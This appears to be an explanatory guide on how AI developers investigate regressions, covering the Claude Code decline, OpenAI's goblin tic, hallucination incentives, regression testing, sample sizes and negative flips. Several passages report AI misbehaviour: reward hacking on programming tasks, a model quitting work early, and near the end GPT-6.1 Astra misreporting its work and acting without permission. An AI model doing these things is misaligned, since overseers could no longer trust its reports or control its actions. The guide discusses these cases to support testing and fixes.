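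These measurements describe a real change in how Claude worked on those projects, but the analysis's explanation for it is much less convincing. The analysis linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning from users, which took effect in stages from March 5. But the number of files Claude read per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, so hiding the reasoning can't have started the decline. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning affected only what users saw, and that logs without visible reasoning could mislead someone measuring it.

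The February decline also came before all three faults that Anthropic later described. One possible cause is Opus 4.6, which was released that month with adaptive thinking on by default. Another is a change in the work, since the user went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in early March. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same tasks on the old and new models with the same settings.

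Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A script that caught Claude trying to stop work too early went off 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to that behavior, so it presumably wasn't running during most of the good period.

The analysis also tried to test the theory that Claude thinks less when servers are busy. After March 8, estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter in the evening and at night than during working hours, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The analysis still concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning, citing low values at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time. This didn't really test the theory, because the analysis accepted it even though the data contradicted its prediction. Some of the 24 hourly values will also be low by chance, and the highest, at 1 a.m., came from only 13 samples.

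Another popular piece of evidence was a benchmark from the company BridgeMind, which announced on April 12 that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that the model had weakened. VentureBeat reports that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, compared the six tasks the two runs had in common and found that the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that drop came from a single invented answer, and BridgeMind hadn't repeated the test.

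The users who suspected economizing were partly right, because all three changes were meant to save time or tokens and all three made the product worse. Anthropic lowered the effort setting on purpose and announced it, but caused the other two problems by accident. None of this shows that Anthropic secretly replaced or weakened the model. The dispute is partly about what counts as weakening a model, since a customer who gets worse code may not care whether the cause is the model or a setting.

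Motives are harder to establish. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic dropped old reasoning more to reduce its own costs than to improve speed. User reports can't settle this, because the change would have looked the same to users either way. Only the company's internal records could show why it made the change.

People handling reports need to separate the complaint from the user's explanation of it. Cherny may well have been right that hiding the reasoning did no harm, but Claude Code had still got worse. If a team closes a report because the user's theory is wrong, it may lose good evidence of a real failure.

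### A changed model, a changed product or changed expectations

Users can also report a decline when the product hasn't changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes the theory that people get used to abilities that once seemed magical and start to notice the flaws. This clearly doesn't explain all the complaints about Claude Code, but it may have contributed to them. Several checks can help distinguish a real decline from a change in users' perception.

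| Check | Changed model or servers | Changed product | Changed expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send saved prompts directly to the model with the original settings | Worse than before | Same as before | Same as before |
| Use an old version of the app with the current model | Still worse than before | Better than the current app | No difference |
| Have people compare old and new answers without knowing which is which | They prefer the old ones | They prefer the old ones | No clear preference |
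| Look at when reports increased | After a change to the model or servers | After a change to the app | Gradually, or after publicity |

The most useful first step is to test the model directly, without the app. In the Claude Code case, requests through the API were unaffected, which suggested that the app was at fault. If the direct test does show a decline, the team still has to work out whether the model or its servers caused it. A habit that comes from training, such as some GPT models' frequent mentions of goblins, should appear on every server, while a fault like Anthropic's 2025 routing error depends on which server handles the request.

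The Codex investigation adds the possibility that people have started using the product differently. If sessions have become longer and involve more tools, users may get worse results even though all the tests in the table show no change. The team can check for this by comparing recent sessions with older ones of the same length and complexity.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so the team should estimate how much of the decline each one explains instead of stopping at the first that fits. The timing of reports is the weakest check, because publicity often follows a real change within days.

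Comparing old and new answers works only if someone saved the old ones, since people tend to remember the best results and forget the ordinary ones. A developer should keep every version's answers to a fixed set of realistic tasks. Users who depend on a model can do the same with tasks from their own work. If there is no real difference, people comparing 200 pairs will usually choose the old answer between 86 and 114 times. If they choose it 130 times, the decline is almost certainly real, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

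## Why known failures return, and how to test a fix

Finding the cause of a failure doesn't guarantee that the next model won't have it. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often over several releases, and the habit was still there in GPT-5.5, which came out after the company had found the cause.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), these complaints led the company to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can become 2.75 times as common and still be rare, and the increases didn't alarm OpenAI.

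In March 2026, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones (2026) collected phrases users had reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI investigated again, this time looking at which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins.

ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. All other responses together made up 97.5% of the total and contained 33.3% of the goblins, so the ratio of mentions per response is:

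(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. If people everywhere had started talking about goblins more, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across responses.

OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Nobody had intended this, but mentioning the creatures apparently made an answer look playful.

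This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses, because OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. The company therefore tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions tripled from 10 to 30 per 1,000 Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 per 1,000 other answers.

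Later training could then strengthen the habit, because developers often train models on answers that models wrote earlier. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which banned mentions of goblins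 and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

There is good evidence that the reward contributed to the failure, although OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without it. The case also shows that many separate things can make a failure persist, including some that OpenAI could do little about once GPT-5.5 was in training.

### Training that still rewards the failure

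OpenAI could remove the goblin reward without losing much, but some failures improve a model's scores on tests that developers care about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models keep inventing facts. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an unsure model scores higher on average by guessing.

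Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 30, the first model responds "I don't know", while the second model guesses and gets six right.

| | Admits ignorance | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 76 |
| False answers | 0 | 24 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 70 | 76 |
| Score if each error costs one point | 70 | 52 |

A developer who chooses between the two models by their usual score will pick the one that gave 24 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave only partial credit. Adding one more test for hallucination doesn't help much if the other tests still reward guessing.

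They recommend changing the existing tests so that each question states how confident the model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, an error costs t / (1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then gains from answering only if:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0, which is the same as p > t

At a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. (The paper gives two, which seems to be a slip.)

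The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. Some errors have other sources. The same paper argues that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Human raters may also contribute because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward signals based on their choices pass on that preference.

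The failure has persisted, whatever its mix of causes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones were wrong. These figures apply to the study's test questions and would probably differ in ordinary use.

Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with the habit of starting answers with "Certainly", which one test can deal with because avoiding the word hardly affects a model's other scores. The habit of mentioning goblins is probably similar. For any known failure, a team should ask which scores would fall if the failure disappeared. If an important score would fall, the team has to change how it calculates that score, or the next round of training is likely to bring the failure back.

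### How the next model inherits a failure

A new model can pick up a habit from training data that an older model generated, as GPT-5.5 did. Removing the reward that first produced the habit doesn't remove examples of it from the data, so the team has to search the data too.

A habit can also spread beyond the setting where a developer trains it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated this in two small models. They trained the models to mention goblins when the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", then tested them with that prompt and many others. In a second version, they added answers that the original models had given with no system prompt to the training data, to preserve their normal behavior.

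| Model | Training | Goblins with the training prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With the original model's answers | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the original model's answers | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The habit spread widely after ordinary training but mostly did not spread when the models were also trained on their old answers. In reinforcement learning, a related method cut reward hacking on programming tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

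Habits spread most from prompts that produced behavior close to the model's default. With a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds a lot like Nerdy, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher than with other prompts, so the habit spread relatively little. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's findings. Goblins were also highly concentrated under Nerdy, but ChatGPT has so many users that even a small spread beyond it was noticeable, and reusing the model's answers in training could then increase that spread.

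Earlier training can also affect how far a habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt. When they later taught it sycophancy with other prompts, the sycophancy spread further than it would have without the goblin training. Developers therefore can't assume that habits trained at different times are independent.

Failures can also return because training schedules overlap. If a developer starts training a new model every six weeks, and each takes 12 weeks to release, two models are already in training when an engineer finds the cause of a failure. The engineer's correction to the training data may come too late for both. Another model may be affected if the team waits for proof, so it should list the models in training as soon as it suspects a cause, test early versions of each, and decide whether to add a short round of corrective training before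 release.

Many weaknesses do disappear between versions. *ProbeLLM* (2026) mapped the failures of successive models and separated those that newer versions had fixed from those that persisted. In the more advanced models, the remaining failures were increasingly in niche scientific subjects. Users' complaints also change. Crashes made up 146 of 245 reported problems with the first Qwen models, but Yu and colleagues found that wrong output became more prominent in later versions. So a drop in old failures doesn't show that a model has fewer failures overall.

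### Fixes that leave the cause in place

An instruction in the system prompt can make a failure disappear within hours, and the team may then stop looking for the cause. The Codex instruction suppressed a habit that GPT-5.5 still had. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. Testers should also run tests without each prompt patch, because a test that always includes the patch can't show whether a new model still needs it.

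A prompt patch also works only where the developer puts it. In early May, a writer at TidBITS, a site about Apple products, was preparing a presentation when ChatGPT repeatedly mentioned goblins, in lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." The writer eventually banned goblins in their own custom instructions. OpenAI described the instruction only for Codex, so ChatGPT may not have had it. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) nevertheless presents the episode as a failure of OpenAI's fixes.

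The ban appeared twice in Codex's instructions, which were more than 3,500 words long. Every added line can interact with the others, as Anthropic found when adding an instruction to be brief made Claude Code worse.

Other fixes cover only the wording that users reported. OpenAI first checked for goblins and gremlins, and learned about the raccoons and pigeons only later. If it had banned just the first two words, the model might have switched to trolls. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that lists of banned words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgment. A model told not to say "great question" can still praise a terrible plan. Fixes for jailbreaks have the same problem on a larger scale, because attackers can keep producing variants.

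Xiaomi's test for repeated tool calls shows how a test can be too narrow. Its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro sometimes called the same tool repeatedly. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi counted a repetition only if one response contained calls with the same tool name and effectively identical inputs. A model that repeated the call in its next response, or changed one input slightly, would pass. A program can easily count repetitions under this definition, but Xiaomi needs a broader test before it can say that the model has stopped repeating itself.

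Sometimes nobody writes a test for a known failure. The goblins didn't lower OpenAI's scores on any of its evaluations, and the company noticed them again in March partly because users did. After the first investigation in November, OpenAI could have checked whether the habit was growing by counting a few dozen words in each later model's answers, which takes very little computing.

### Low-ranked failures and unpopular fixes

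OpenAI was probably right in November that a stray goblin did little harm, and a team that ranks failures by harm should put goblins near the bottom. But the reward behind them continued to influence training, and the same process could have spread something worse, such as a habit of dismissing users' doubts. It makes sense to investigate a few minor failures each month if they are easy to measure and nobody can explain them, because this takes little effort and can reveal faults in training.

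The team should also reconsider a failure's low rank if it becomes more common over successive releases. Suppose a failure rate starts at 2% and rises by a fifth with each of five releases. Each increase is small enough to miss, but the rate reaches about 5%. Comparing each model with a fixed older version, as well as with its predecessor, makes the trend much easier to see.

Some failures return because people miss what the fix removed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that after the protests over GPT-4o's removal in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT that would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o and would act like a friend only if the user wanted that.

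Restoring a model's friendly manner can also bring back errors. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer relying on them would have missed these problems.

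Letting users choose a personality is a reasonable compromise, but developers should test how the model behaves when an optional personality is not selected, because the goblins started in one.

### Choosing a fix

A quick fix usually reaches only part of the problem, and a thorough one takes longer. The times below are rough.

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Everything that the update changed | Improvements are lost, and older failures return |
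| Prompt change | Minutes to hours | Products that use the prompt | Other tasks may suffer |
| Filter on requests or answers | Hours to weeks | Cases that the filter recognizes | Harmless cases are blocked, and variants get through |
| Product change | Days to weeks | Users of one feature | People may lose something they like |
| Retraining | Usually weeks to months | Every product that uses the new model | New failures can appear anywhere |

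A rollback is the obvious choice when a failure starts with an update and the earlier version worked well. It wouldn't have solved the goblin problem, because GPT-5.4 had it too. Retiring Nerdy, a product change, could remove at most about two thirds of the goblin mentions, because the rest came from responses that didn't use Nerdy.

For a dangerous failure, the team should usually combine a quick fix with a slow one, such as having the assistant look up every dose while the team retrains the model. The lookup should stay until the retrained model passes the tests without it, and perhaps longer, because a second safeguard is worth having when an error can kill someone.

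Developers can sometimes replace a model quickly. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it with a version that repeated itself less. The new version kept the same name, but Xiaomi published the exact time of the switch, so customers could work out which version had produced a result.

### Building a regression test

A regression test checks whether a failure has returned and whether the fix has damaged anything else. It should start with the original conversation, because that is the one case in which the failure is known to have occurred. But a model can easily pass this case and fail a similar one, especially if the team used the conversation in training. The test therefore needs several kinds of prompts. For the goblins, they might be:

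| Kind of prompt | Example | Correct behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | The question that produced the "filthy little goblins" | No creatures |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words, in German, or with another personality | No creatures |
| Related form | A question that once produced a troll or a raccoon | No creatures |
| Harmless look-alike | A request for a fairy tale, or a question about pigeons | Creatures, as requested |

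The test needs the harmless look-alikes because a model that never mentions any animal would pass the rest of it. If the failure is a wrong dose, the look-alikes would be ordinary questions about medicines that the assistant should answer. Without them, a team could appear to fix the failure by making the assistant refuse everything.

Wu and colleagues suggest measuring both the share of answers that contain the pattern and the share in which a reviewer judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers mention a creature and 20 of those mentions are unnecessary, so the rates are 3% and 2%. An ideal fix would lower them to 1% and 0%, keeping the ten legitimate mentions. A fix that lowered both to 0% would look better in a word count but would have made ten good answers worse.

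The team should keep some paraphrases away from the people who develop the fix. If they tune a prompt until it passes 50 examples, those passes are little evidence that it works on others. Adding new paraphrases from user reports also helps, because users describe problems in ways the team wouldn't think of.

### How many samples a comparison needs

To check whether a fix has worked, the team runs the old and new versions on the same kinds of prompts and compares their failure rates. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of samples for each version is roughly:

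n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2% to 1%, this is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 samples per version.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Samples per version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 120 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 520 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

A fix that nearly eliminates a failure is therefore much easier to confirm than one that halves it. The table also shows why gradual increases go unnoticed. A team needs about 21,000 samples per version to detect a rise from 2% to 2.4%, but fewer than 600 to detect a rise from 2% to 5%.

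These numbers hold only if the samples are independent. If the team runs one conversation 2,300 times, it learns a lot about that conversation but little about other users' conversations. It is usually better to run 230 different prompts ten times each and to treat the prompt as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

Results can also vary between complete runs of a test. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compared models before and after a narrow round of training, using 58 tasks and three runs per model. The updated model completed 23.0% of its attempts without any of nine kinds of failure. Its worst run, at 20.7%, was better than the best run of either comparison model, at 19.0%. Only one of the nine failures, repeating steps, clearly changed. For the others, the ranges of the old and new runs overlapped, so the differences could have been chance.

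Reporting the range of several runs is a good habit, but three runs are very few. Even if two models are identical, there is about a 10% chance that all three runs of one will beat all three of the other. The study compared 13 measures in this way, so one of them could be expected to show a clear separation by luck.

### Negative flips

A new model can have a better average score and still fail on prompts that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call such a case a negative flip. Suppose two versions answer the same 1,000 questions:

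| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The benchmark score rises from 80% to 85%, but the model now gets 60 questions wrong that it used to get right. People who relied on those answers will correctly say that the product got worse for them. These negative flips are one reason user reports can contradict a benchmark when both are accurate.

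Yan and colleagues defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) as the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong, which is 6% in the example. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) added the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which is 60 / 150, or 40%. Some newer work divides the number of flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 7.5%. A report should therefore state which denominator it uses.

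Updates to language models can also cause negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right. In *MUSCLE* (2024), researchers at Apple found negative flip rates above 60% for some updates and tasks, and more flips when the overall improvement was small. They trained an adapter, a small addition to the new model, to keep it compatible with the old one. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut the flip rate from about 10% to 6%. For classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve the margin by which the old model preferred the right answer, because a small change can reverse a narrow preference.

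Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which answers would flip after a model update. One of their examples is a word problem about a teacher with five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. The old model correctly gave the total as 7,425 dollars. The new one answered 2,925, the result of counting only one weekday's classes instead of five.

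Across updates to several families of small open models, the new model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simple math. For harder math and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every update. Some of the evidence is thin, since one programming test had only 10 to 17 flips per update.

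Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky requests back to the old model, which amounts to a partial rollback. This could help with a few important tasks, but the developer would have to run two models and still couldn't be sure of catching the worst flips. A simpler use of the same idea is to have people read the riskiest cases before release.

Randomness in a model's answers can create false flips. If both versions answer a question correctly 80% of the time, a single try with each will produce a negative flip 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), even though nothing has changed. Sheng and Lu avoided this by always choosing the most probable token. A developer whose product uses random choices should instead run each apparent flip about 20 more times on both versions.

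Flips in behavior can matter more than flips in answers. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become less lazy but had regressed in two other areas: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Training a model to finish more of its work could naturally make it push ahead like this, although the two changes may be unrelated. If OpenAI had tested only for laziness, the model would have looked ready to release. Tests of a fix should therefore also cover the failures that the opposite behavior would cause.

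### When to close a report

A team can close a report once the failure rate has fallen to an acceptable level on the original case and its paraphrases, the model still handles harmless look-alikes correctly, the test is set to run routinely on future models, and the failure has also become rarer in the live product. If only a prompt patch or a filter is preventing the failure, the team should mark the report as "mitigated" and leave it open. By this standard, the Codex goblin report would have stayed open until a later model passed the test with the instruction removed.

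The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. For goblins, a clear drop is enough. For a wrong dose, the team might require a rate below one in 1,000, and they would need about 3,000 tries with no failures to support that claim.

User reports provide a further check after the release. If a failure used to bring in five reports a week and the fix did nothing, the chance of getting no reports for two weeks is well below 1%. If it brought in only one a month, the team has to wait three months before the chance of getting none falls to 5%. This check works only if people are as willing to report as before. Some will have given up, and others will stop looking once they hear that the problem is fixed.

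The person who sent the report should hear the result. A useful reply says whether engineers reproduced the failure, what they changed and when, what remains unsolved, and how to reopen the report. For the invented complaint about a coding assistant that rewrote test files, it could read:

> Thank you for your report of November 3. We reproduced the problem in 31 of 100 tries. When the app summarized a long session, it sometimes dropped your instructions. Version 4.3, released today, keeps them, and the problem occurred in 1 of 300 tries. It can still happen in sessions you started before the update, so we suggest starting a new one. If you see it again, you can reply with the session and we will reopen this report.

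The reply gives a rate, doesn't promise that the failure is gone, and explains how to avoid the remaining risk. If the team couldn't reproduce the failure, or has decided that a fix would do more harm than good, it should say so instead of closing the report silently. A user who knows that the team won't fix the problem can at least look for another way to do the work.

Developers can't answer every thumbs-down, but they can publish a list of known failures. The list should include unsolved failures, because users need the warning most while the failure is still happening. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a step toward this in September 2026, when it described six kinds of misbehavior from the previous six months and said it would publish such reports sooner, even if it hadn't fully explained or mitigated the behavior. Entries for jailbreaks and other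 attacks should leave out the method until the developer has a defense.
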